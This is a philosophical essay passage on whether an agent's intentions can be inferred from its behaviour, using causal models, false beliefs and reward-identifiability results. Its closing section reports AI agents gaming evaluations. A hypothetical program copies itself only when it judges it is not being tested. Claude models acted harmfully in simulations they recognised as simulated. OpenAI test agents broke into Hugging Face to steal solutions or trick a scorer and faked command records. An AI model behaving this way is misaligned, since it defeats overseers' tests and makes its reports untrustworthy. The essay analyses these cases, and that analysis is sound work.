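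Yet the test would often still work. Suppose a person turns on the heater when they think the room would otherwise be cold, and is wrong one time in ten. If the room would be cold in bad weather and warm in good weather, the heater is on during 90% of bad days and 10% of good ones, so whether it is on still clearly depends on the weather.

### Mistakes that people make every time

Averaging over many cases doesn't help if the agent is always wrong in the same way. When people perform magical rites to stay healthy, for example, there is no larger set of successful rites to average over.

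Compagno's conclusion that nobody could observe this aim is too pessimistic. If people perform the rites when they are ill and stop when they recover, an observer could see that their behaviour depends on their health, even though their health doesn't depend on their behaviour. Compagno and Zennaro's definition excludes health because it requires the aim to be an effect of the action.

Dropping this requirement would count too many outcomes as intended. Suppose some villagers dance for rain during every drought and stop when rain comes. A gardener waters her plants during every drought and also stops when rain comes. Neither activity causes rain. If responding to rain were enough to show intention, the gardener would be watering her plants in order to make it rain. If we keep the requirement, we can identify her real aim, which is wet soil, but we have to look for the dancers' aim among the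 real effects of dancing. We might conclude that they dance to bring the village together.

One could distinguish the dancers from the gardener by telling them all that what they are doing will not bring rain. If the dancers believe this, they have a reason to stop, while the gardener carries on because she never thought that watering would bring rain. This is a good test, but it changes the dancers' beliefs and isn't an intervention on the true causal model. Dancing already had no effect on the rain, so telling the dancers this changes nothing in that model. The same is true if we tell the drinker that his bottle contains petrol.

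Scheffler's cat, which waits at a hole where no mouse lives, is easier for a structural account, because a mouse could appear and the cat would then catch it. Nothing that could happen in the dancers' situation would make their dancing bring rain. A defender of the account could imagine a world where dancing brings rain, but would need a reason for choosing that world over one where watering plants brings rain. The obvious reason is that the dancers believe dancing brings rain.

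### The nephew and his uncle

A person can also be wrong about who or what something is. Ward and colleagues discuss a case in which Louis sets out by car to kill his uncle. On the way, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

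Louis's causal model has separate variables for the pedestrian's death and his uncle's death, but in the true model they are the same variable. If we use the true model and guarantee his uncle's death, Louis has no reason to set out, so his uncle's death counts as intended, even when it happens on the road. In Louis's own model, hitting the pedestrian leaves his uncle alive, so the accident doesn't produce the outcome he wants and he doesn't intend it.

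Using Louis's model solves the problem of mistaken identity, but his nervousness raises another one. Suppose Louis had known that his uncle often walked along that road, and had foreseen that he might lose control of the car and hit him. His model would then include this way of killing his uncle, so the subjective definition could count him as intentionally causing the death even though he had lost control. This is Davidson's problem of an intention that causes an act in the wrong way, and it remains even when the agent has no false beliefs.

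### How the law treats mistakes

Courts have to judge people who were wrong about the facts. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses mostly English and American law to work out how intent should be defined for algorithms. Under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of attempting something impossible, such as murdering someone who is already dead. The court asks what the person's intention would have been if the facts had been as they believed.

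Taaffe's case is very similar to the drinker's. Taaffe was carrying cannabis into the country but thought it was currency, and he wrongly believed that importing currency was a crime. The court judged him on the facts as he believed them and found him not guilty. On the true causal model, he would look like someone aiming to import cannabis.

English law once used a more objective test. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the court held that a person intends a foreseeable result if it is a natural consequence of the action. A result was foreseeable if a reasonable person would expect it. Ashton reports that the law soon abandoned this test because it brought direct intention too close to gross negligence, which blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

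Outward facts still matter as evidence. The more obvious a consequence was, the harder it is to believe someone who denies having foreseen it. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told jurors that they couldn't look into a man's mind and had to decide what he intended from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. This practice fits the evidential claim much better than the constitutive claim, because the jurors were looking for something they could only infer from the outward facts.

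#### Ashton's desiderata

Ashton lists twelve desiderata for a definition of intent. Four of them refer directly to the agent's viewpoint:

- **Awareness:** an agent can intend only what it is, or could be, aware of.
- **Knowledge of causal effect:** the agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
- **Foreseeable, not likely:** an unlikely result can be intended as long as the agent can foresee it, as when an assassin takes a very long shot.
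- **Subjective judgement:** what matters is the agent's own view of what is foreseeable and what causes what.

Four other desiderata have to be applied from the agent's viewpoint when the agent is mistaken. Ashton writes that an agent can intend a result only if its action causes that result. Taken literally, this conflicts with another desideratum, that intent must not depend on success. The two are consistent if the agent only has to believe that it can cause the result. Ashton's football example suggests this reading, because in it spectators can't intend their team to win unless they believe they can affect the result.

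Intending the means to an end also depends on belief, because an agent may pursue a useless step that it thinks is necessary. Commitment to a later action does too, since someone can commit to meeting a friend without knowing that the friend has left the country. The last of the four concerns side effects, which an agent can intend indirectly, or "obliquely" in Ashton's term. In English law, oblique intent also requires the defendant to have appreciated that the side effect was virtually certain. The drinker didn't appreciate this, so he doesn't obliquely intend to poison himself, although poisoning is a very likely effect of what he does.

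*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes definitions of oblique intent that don't require knowing one internal feature of the actor, the utility function. A court that used the legal test on the drinker wouldn't need to know how much he liked gin, but it would still have to know what he thought was in the bottle.

The remaining four desiderata are easier to state without referring to the agent's internal representations. The agent must have been free to act differently, and it must act, because otherwise intending would be no different from daydreaming. The other two are that intent doesn't depend on success and that a result counts as intended only if it was intended at the time of the action. Neither of these two refers to beliefs, but they prevent an observer from inferring an intention from the result, so the most natural place to look for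 a mistaken agent's intention is in its beliefs.

Including the agent's viewpoint isn't enough to identify an aim, however. On Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe or infer the result, and foresees that its action can cause it. The agent must also either aim at or desire the result, or think that some other available action was less likely to cause it. Smokers know that not smoking is less likely to damage their lungs, so by the second option they directly intend the damage. Ashton defends this option as reflecting how courts infer aims from choices, but it doesn't distinguish an aim from a known by-product.

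### The translation that GPT-4 refused

False beliefs may also explain one of Ward and colleagues' results with GPT-4. A user asked it for an English translation of a French text that contained dangerous instructions, and it complied. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused.

The behavioural definition seems to imply that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge, because its behaviour changed once the user already had it. Ward and colleagues suggest two readings:

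- **A changed belief:** GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the subject. Like Louis, it would have caused something without knowing what it was causing, so the result would be unintentional.
- **A changed goal:** GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start but put being helpful first. When the user named the subject, avoiding harm may have become more important to it. In this case, it may have given the user the knowledge intentionally.

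The refusal is also odd if GPT-4's aim was for the user to have the knowledge. Learning that the user already had it would remove a reason to translate the text, but it wouldn't provide a reason to refuse. The definition can't account for this because it treats every change of policy alike.

In the added sentence, the user both named the subject and said they already knew about it. A better experiment would vary these separately. In one condition, the user would say they already know everything in the text, without naming its subject. In another, they would name the subject and say nothing about what they know. If GPT-4 refused only when the user named the subject, the guarantee would not explain its change of behaviour.

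Naming the subject would still leave both readings open, because it could change either a belief or a goal. If GPT-4 correctly answered a question about the text's subject in a separate conversation, the first reading would be less plausible, although a system may recognise something when asked and overlook it while translating. Whatever the answer, this would be a test of what GPT-4 believed, which the behavioural definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

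Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the observer's causal model has to match the agent's. They defend this assumption for GPT-4 by pointing out that it adapts fairly well to many tasks, including programming and translation. But general competence isn't enough, because GPT-4 could be good at translating and still be wrong about what a particular text is for.

### Putting the agent's model back

The simplest fix is to define intention in terms of the agent's own causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition already works this way, because it uses the agent's own probabilities.

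Suppose the drinker thinks there is a 1% chance that the bottle contains petrol. With the same utilities as before, drinking is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 to him. If someone guaranteed him the gin he expects to get from drinking, leaving the bottle would be worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so he would leave it. If someone instead guaranteed the petrol he might get, leaving the bottle would be worth −1, so he would still drink. So whatever the bottle actually contains, he intends to drink gin and not petrol, even though he knows petrol is possible.

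Compagno and Zennaro accept that if they dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge, they would have to consider the agent's epistemic state, meaning what it knows and believes. They refer to Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), in *Intents in Actions*, and leave changing their own model for future work. Their framework would need one model of how the agent thinks the room works and another of how the room really works. The agent's rule would respond to the temperature it expects, while the heater would affect the real temperature. They warn that an observer may then be unable to discover the agent's exact intention from data alone.

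#### What this costs

This repair doesn't have to make the definition less universal. Ashton says that an agent needs its own causal model, among other things, to have intentions, and that anything might meet these requirements, not just an algorithm. One can apply the same definition to an ant, a company or a program by asking what its model implies. An agent without a model then has no intentions. But the repair gives up the claim that intention can be defined without internal representations.

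Allowing for false beliefs also makes it harder to tell what a simple system is trying to do. Suppose someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, and the thermostat turns the heating off. We could say that it is trying to keep the room warm and falsely believes that the room is already warm. Or we could say that it is trying to keep its own sensor warm, and has succeeded. A structural account that considers only real effects tends to support the second description, because the thermostat's behaviour counts as effective under it. To defend the first, we need some reason to treat the sensor's state as representing the room's temperature.

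Model-free agents pose a different problem, because there may be no clear answer to whether such an agent expected a particular result, even with full access to its code. Ashton thinks that in other algorithms, a wrong estimate of what an action will do can be observed, which is an advantage over judging humans.

Ashton also worries that an algorithm might learn a false model that suits its own objectives. Under a purely subjective definition of intention, a system that never learned to predict harm would never intend it. When people deliberately avoid knowing something, courts sometimes treat them as if they knew it. Applying this rule to an algorithm would require showing that it avoided the knowledge for a reason, which would mean establishing something about its aims.

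### What competent behaviour reveals

A defender of the structural account could argue that we can learn an agent's model from its behaviour. An agent that performs well in many conditions must be sensitive to how the world works, so its choices should show what it believes about the world. Two theorems make this idea precise.

#### The robust agent theorem

The first theorem comes from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Consider a person who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. They get a payoff of 1 for carrying it on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. We know these payoffs but not how likely the person thinks rain is.

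Suppose we make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, and the person knows q. If they believe the natural probability of rain is p, their total probability of rain is q + (1 − q)p, and they should start carrying the umbrella when this passes 1/2. If they switch at q = 0.375, we can infer without asking them that p is 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Richens and Everitt generalise this method to whole causal models. Their theorem applies to an agent that chooses well after any of a wide range of interventions on its surroundings, including random mixtures of interventions. It also assumes that:

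- the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that its payoff depends on, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain
- no single decision is best in all conditions
- the observer knows the agent's utility function.

If the agent always chooses optimally, then in almost all such environments its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its payoff. The exceptions are environments whose probabilities happen to balance exactly.

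The theorem also has an approximate version. If the agent's expected payoff is always within δ of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities has an upper bound that shrinks to zero with δ and is roughly proportional to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal connections.

In the umbrella example, if δ = 0.1, the person may switch when the total probability of rain is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. If the true p is 0.2, an observer who assumed the person chose perfectly would then infer a p between about 0.11 and 0.27.

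The condition on the agent's decision excludes many cases of intention. Someone who lights a fire for warmth changes the temperature, and their payoff depends on the temperature.

#### The general agent theorem

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, covers agents that change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. An action's effects depend only on the current state, and this relationship doesn't change over time. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

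To find the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the observer proceeds as follows:

1. Give the agent a choice between two goals. For one, it has to repeat the action a fixed number of times and get the result at most k times. For the other, it has to get the result more than k times.
2. Arrange the goals so that the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.
3. Repeat this with different values of k until the agent's choice switches.
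4. Divide the value of k at the switch by the number of repetitions to estimate the probability.

Suppose the agent repeats the action ten times and the true probability of the result is 0.3. The chance of getting the result at most twice is 0.38, and at most three times, 0.65. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of about 3/10.

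If p is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that an estimate of this kind is wrong by at most:

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.15 for goals of 21 steps and about 0.015 for goals of 2,001 steps. An agent that can pursue longer goals therefore reveals a more accurate model. An agent that is only good at one-step goals need not reveal any model, because its choices can be optimal without determining the probabilities.

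#### Whether this helps with mistaken agents

Both theorems guarantee that the recovered model is close to the true one if the agent performs well. This guarantee is of little use for the drinker. An observer who already knows the true model learns little from an approximation of it. The drinker's model matters where it differs from the true one, and there he performs badly. Suppose we ask him to get gin when a real bottle of gin is beside the bottle of petrol, and he is certain to choose the petrol. He fails every time on a goal he could have achieved, so δ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

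The methods are more useful than the guarantees. Suppose the person with the umbrella thinks the natural probability of rain is 0.4 when it is really 0.2. They will switch at q = 1/6, because 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5. An observer who works backwards from the switch gets the probability the person believes, 0.4, rather than the true one. This works as long as the person chooses well given their beliefs. We could test the drinker similarly by offering him a choice between £10 if the bottle contains gin and £10 if a coin lands heads. If he bets on the bottle, we have evidence about his belief without asking him.

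But the observer has to know what the agent wants. In the umbrella example we assumed certain payoffs, and in the bet we assumed that the drinker wants £10. If we know neither the agent's aim nor its beliefs, the same choice may fit several combinations of the two. A man who drinks from a bottle of petrol may want gin and believe it is gin, or he may want petrol and know it is petrol. An observer using a structural account of intention would therefore need to know the agent's aim to discover its model, and vice versa.

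We can get around this for some agents by assigning them goals. If a robot pursues whatever goals we give it, we can infer its model from how it pursues them, then use that model to interpret what it does when nobody has given it a goal. This assumes that the robot uses the same model in both situations. We can't assign goals to an ant, but we can give it choices between outcomes that we have other reasons to think it wants.

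One could also object that each theorem shows only that an observer can calculate a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent has a model inside it. An observer could do the same with a huge table listing the right move for every situation and goal, although the table might not contain anything we would ordinarily call a picture of the world.

A structural theorist could use this objection as a defence. If an agent's pattern of choices is enough to determine its model, perhaps having that model consists in making choices with that pattern. The drinker's belief would then be a fact about how he would choose between bottles, bets and drinks, and a structural account could include it without mentioning anything inside him. This account is much better than one that uses only the true causal model, because it allows agents to be wrong.

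It would need a very large set of hypothetical choices, though, and would have to determine the agent's aims and beliefs together. If an ant can choose between only a few paths, its choices may not vary enough to determine either.

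## Different intentions behind the same behaviour

Two people may light a fire on the same winter night, one for heat and the other for light. On a bright winter morning, the first might still light a fire, but the second might not. A structural account can distinguish their intentions because it defines intention by what agents would do in other situations as well as by what they have done.

If two agents had different aims but acted alike in every possible test, that would be a bigger problem for the constitutive claim, though not for the evidential one. To judge a counterexample, we therefore have to ask whether some further test could distinguish the agents.

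### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Even someone who knows what an agent would do in every situation may be unable to tell what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent using a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each state. The planner, which contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy, and an observer sees only that policy.

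Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a person takes an apple and leaves an orange. At least three explanations fit this choice:

| Explanation | Value of the apple | Value of the orange | How the person chooses |
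|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the fruit with the highest value |
| Minimiser of the negative | −1 | 0 | Takes the fruit with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the apple whatever the values are |

Offering other fruit doesn't help us tell the maximiser from the minimiser. If a pear is worth 2 to the maximiser, it is worth −2 to the minimiser, and both take the pear. Multiplying every value by −1 turns the highest into the lowest, so the two make the same choice from any set of options.

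Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with milder kinds of ambiguity. Adding 10 to the value of every fruit changes neither the person's choices nor which fruit they prefer. If we have only seen the person choose between apples and oranges, we don't know where pears rank, but we can find out by offering pears. But unless we know that the person always takes the option they value most, watching them in more situations may never reveal what they want.

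A wrong guess can lead someone who tries to help to make a bad choice. Suppose each fruit's value lies between −1 and 1, and a helper must choose one for this person. Whichever fruit the helper picks, it could be worth 2 less than the other. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

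#### Whether the minimiser has a different aim

The minimiser isn't a convincing example of a person with a different aim. Someone who reliably gets apples, and finds another way when the first fails, seems to want apples. Giving apples a value of −1 and having the person choose the lowest number looks like a change of notation.

Reading a program's code wouldn't settle this either. One program might store 1 for warmth and choose the action with the highest number, while another stores −1 and chooses the lowest. We could say the second program seeks what it dislikes, or that a lower number means it likes something more. A representational theorist also needs a rule for choosing between these descriptions.

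Weakness of will is a more realistic problem. Suppose a woman eats cake every evening. She may want the cake, or she may want to lose weight and lack self-control. Asking a friend to hide the cake would suggest that she wants to lose weight. But an observer could still say that she wants cake and has an irrational fear of keeping it in the house. To reject this explanation, we have to assume something like the principle that people's plans for tomorrow show their aims better than what they do when the cake is in front of them.

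Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that nobody can deduce them from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational and conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

Ward and colleagues' theorem about the behavioural and subjective definitions of intention assumes that the agent always chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. This excludes agents that minimise their expected utility. Suppose a maximiser values warmth at 1 and lighting a fire at −0.1, while a minimiser assigns the opposite values. Both light a fire in a cold room, and neither does if someone guarantees warmth. Both therefore intend to be warm on the behavioural definition, but the minimiser has no intention on the subjective one, because by its own values lighting the fire is worth −0.9 and leaving it unlit is worth 0.

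#### What simplicity can add

One might hope to solve the problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any explanation that fits the policy is enough to calculate it in one short step, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
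2. "The agent wants nothing and follows this policy" is hardly longer than a description of the policy, so it is close to the simplest explanation.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes very little code. Every explanation therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which steps like adding a minus sign are short, and this seems fair.

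They also argue that the explanations people would accept are more complicated than the policy. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An acceptable explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and for each good, such as chocolate or wine. It would also include choices that the policy doesn't settle, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported mostly by informal evidence.

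Simplicity is more useful once we assume a planner. If we assume the person takes the fruit they value most, "prefers apples" is simpler than "prefers apples until 2030 and oranges afterwards". Orseau and colleagues' calculation works this way, assuming in advance how agents head for their balloons.

#### Partial identifiability

Later results show how much an observer can learn about an agent's goal if the planner is known. A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to the option's value. If such an agent takes the apple 88% of the time, the apple is worth about 2 more than the orange, because ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2. An agent that always takes the better fruit reveals less, because it would take the apple every time whether the apple were worth 2 more or 200 more.

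Behaviour leaves more of the goal undetermined when a task has several steps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which reward functions an observer can't tell apart, given different kinds of data. Suppose a person walks through the kitchen to fetch wood for a fire. We could add a reward for entering the kitchen and subtract the same amount when they leave or the task ends. If they value present and future rewards equally, this changes none of their choices. An observer therefore can't tell from these choices whether the person values entering the kitchen for its own sake.

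Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that an observer can recover a noisily rational agent's reward function, up to a constant, if the agent pursues the same reward in two sufficiently different environments. For example, a bonus and a penalty that cancel out in one house may not cancel out in a house with a different layout. So once we know the planner, more tests can remove much of the remaining ambiguity.

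### Two effects that always occur together

The usual structural test for intention is to vary one effect at a time, which is impossible if two effects always occur together. For example, in a two-person race where ties are impossible, a runner may want to win, or she may want her rival to lose. Nobody can guarantee one of these outcomes without the other.

The two aims lead to the same behaviour in a two-person race, but we can tell them apart by adding a third runner. If the rival falls, a runner who wants to win keeps going to beat the third runner, while one who only wants her rival to lose can slow down.

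Some effects are inseparable in every situation. A carpenter who makes a tabletop with three straight sides also gives it three corners. These can't be separate variables in a causal model, because no intervention could change one without changing the other.

The best structural reply is to look for a further aim. One carpenter may want three sides so that three people can sit down, and another may want three corners to put lamps on. A round table with three chairs would satisfy the first but not the second. If their further aims don't differ, the remaining difference seems to be that one thinks of the tabletop as having three sides and the other as having three corners. A representational theorist may count this as a difference in intention, but a defender of the constitutive claim can reasonably deny that it is a difference in aim.

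### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone speaks to it, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own, only that of its programmers.

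We can build a similar case for intention. Suppose a robot has a table that lists what a certain person would do next after every possible series of observations in a lifetime. The robot follows the table, so it lights fires in cold rooms, leaves them unlit in warm ones and turns on a heater when the wood is damp. It would get the same result as the person on every structural test. But it never works out how to get warm, so it seems not to intend warmth.

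No such robot could mislead an observer in practice. With ten yes/no observations a minute, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible series after 100 minutes, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The evidential claim therefore holds, because any real robot that behaved so flexibly would have to work in some other way.

The constitutive claim also has to cover the imaginary robot. A defender could appeal to the table's history. The entry for a cold room is "light the fire" because the person whose behaviour it copies wanted warmth, so the aim might belong to that person rather than to the robot. But if someone had filled in an identical table by tossing coins, the robot would behave the same way despite having a different history. Its present and possible behaviour would then not settle whether an intention lies behind it.

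It is simpler to accept that the robot intends warmth. We can't really imagine a table of this size, so our sense that the robot has no aims may be unreliable. But if the robot does intend warmth, we have to reject Bratman's view that intentions prompt reasoning about means, because the robot doesn't reason about anything.

### A plan dropped before any action

Suppose Anna decides at breakfast to resign on Friday and changes her mind at lunch. Ben never thinks about resigning. Both spend the morning answering emails in the same way. Pandžić and colleagues' measures would give Anna and Ben the same scores, because the measures use only what happened.

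A structural account can distinguish Anna from Ben if it includes what each would have done in other circumstances. If a landlord had offered them a two-year lease near the office at ten o'clock, Anna would have refused and Ben would have accepted. Although they behaved alike, a test that morning could have separated them. After lunch, an observer could discover the difference only if Anna remembered her plan and told someone about it.

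Anna, who intends to resign, would refuse a lease, but so would a colleague who expected to lose his job on Friday, so the refusal doesn't prove an intention to resign. If both learned that resigning required a form, only Anna would go and get one. This reply uses Bratman's idea that an intention leads a person to look for means, but treats it as a pattern of possible behaviour.

The reply works less well if the test itself creates the intention. Suppose the landlord's offer would make Ben realise how unhappy he is, so that he would decide on the spot to resign and refuse the lease. Suppose also that any other question about his future would have the same effect. He would then respond to every test as Anna does, although at ten o'clock she had decided to resign and he had not.

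A defender could look for subtler differences, such as a pause before Ben answers. If there were none, the defender would have to say that Ben already intended to resign. This is hard to believe, because being ready to form an intention isn't the same as having one.

### Davidson's climber

In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His wish and his belief caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

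We can compare him with a second climber who has the same wish and belief and lets go on purpose. Compagno would ask whether each would have let go if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight. Neither would have, so this counterfactual wrongly implies that both let go in order to be rid of it. The table shows what other tests would probably find:

| What the climber learns beforehand | Climber who lets go on purpose | Climber who loses his nerve |
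|---|---|---|
| A ledge is about to take the other man's weight | Holds on | Holds on |
| Loosening his hold won't release the rope | Holds on | Holds on |
| Only pulling a cord will release the rope | Pulls the cord | Trembles, but doesn't pull the cord |

In the first row, being rid of the weight is guaranteed, so both the unnerving wish and the reason to let go disappear. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition therefore also counts both climbers as intending this outcome. The second row similarly fails to separate them because the unnerved climber no longer believes that loosening his hold would free him.

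The third row does separate them, because it changes the means. A structural account that requires Nagel's plasticity can therefore handle the climber case well. It may even help explain what Davidson meant by an intention causing an act "in the right way".

A critic could change the example so that the climber's nerves always produce whichever movement would release the rope. He would then pull the cord without choosing to. But his nerves would get him what he wants so reliably that it is less clear that he acts unintentionally.

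#### Whether deviant cases are outliers

Compagno argues that Davidson's examples stop being convincing when we consider the relation between means and ends more generally. He cites the philosopher John Searle, who found that in such cases either the content of the intention isn't the cause, or the causal connection is too irregular for anyone to plan on. For instance, nobody could plan to drop a man by becoming nervous. Compagno adds that statistical models trained on extreme outliers often predict worse than those trained on regular data, so someone who wants to predict behaviour should usually ignore deviant cases.

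This is reasonable advice for predicting what climbers will do, but it doesn't show what this climber intended. Deviant cases may also be common among the events we want to explain. Suppose that 1 climber in 100,000 drops a partner on purpose and 3 in 100,000 do so out of nervousness. Both kinds are outliers among climbers, but nervousness caused three quarters of the drops. An observer who ignored deviant cases would be wrong about most of the drops.

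The reply also does little to defend the constitutive claim, which a single genuine counterexample would refute. Searle's point about plannable regularity helps more, because it suggests an outward difference like the one in the cord test. His other point concerns the content of the intention, which a structural account leaves out.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson's 1963 challenge is harder to answer. He pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. He argued that we can explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it only by saying that the reason someone acts on causes the action.

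Suppose Clara visits her aunt on Sunday. She enjoys her aunt's company and hopes to inherit her house. If the hope isn't strong enough to make her visit, a structural test correctly identifies her aunt's company as her reason for going, because she would still go if the house were already hers, but not if she could see her aunt elsewhere that day.

Now suppose that either reason would be enough. Clara goes for the company and doesn't think about the house. Her brother goes for the house and doesn't think about the company. If we guarantee only one outcome, each sibling still goes because of the other outcome. If we guarantee both, they stay at home. The two outcomes therefore form a smallest set for each sibling, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, both siblings have both aims. That result was right for Louis, who wanted to kill two people, but it is wrong for Clara and her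 brother, who each have only one of the aims.

Compagno rejects the idea that an agent must have exactly one primary reason, which he thinks comes from treating intentions as causes. He allows an agent to intend several effects at once. People do often have several aims, but Davidson's challenge is compatible with this, because it requires only that a person can have a reason and not act on it.

The unused reason is like a hospital's backup generator. The mains power the lights, but the generator would have started if the mains had failed. Cutting off one supply at a time doesn't show which one is powering the lights now. An engineer would check whether the generator is running. Similarly, we would need to find out what led to Clara's decision, and that happened inside her.

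A defender of the structural account could look for smaller differences in behaviour. Perhaps the brother asks about the will, or leaves early when he hears that a lawyer has already dealt with it. The siblings might also give different answers if asked why they came. An answer is behaviour too, but it shows which reason each sibling acted on only if we treat it as a report of what they were thinking. If we don't, this pair seems to be the best counterexample to the constitutive claim.

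### Agents that know they are tested

An agent may also behave like others on purpose, in order to conceal its aim. Suppose a program wants to copy itself to another computer. Doing so is worth 10 to it in ordinary use, but costs it 90 in a test, because its developers would delete it. If it thinks there is a probability t that it is being tested, copying itself is worthwhile only if:

10(1 − t) > 90t

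This means t must be less than 0.1. If the program can recognise tests, it behaves well in them and copies itself at other times. If it can't, and it knows that more than a tenth of its tasks are tests, it never copies itself. Realistic tests prevent the harm, but they also make the program behave exactly like one that has no wish to copy itself. The two programs would still act differently if they thought tests were rare, so an observer could tell them apart only by changing the programs' beliefs.

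Agents that recognise a test don't always behave better in it. Anthropic recreated cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models in simulated environments, and the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model could act this way whether or not it would ever cause real harm. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, weighed this motive against that of learning how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it. Either motive could lead an agent to search the same private datasets.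 The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. They used an AI model to classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The model classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. This ranking is supported by the fact that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But METR says that the two motives were often hard to distinguish and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

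Written reasoning is better evidence of an aim if the agent isn't trying to impress a reader. These agents wrote openly about faking the records of their actions, and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. The agents therefore had little apparent motive to disguise their aims in their reasoning. However, about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators.

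An agent may sincerely write down one reason and act on another. One way to check is to edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes, as in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. The investigators couldn't try this on the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
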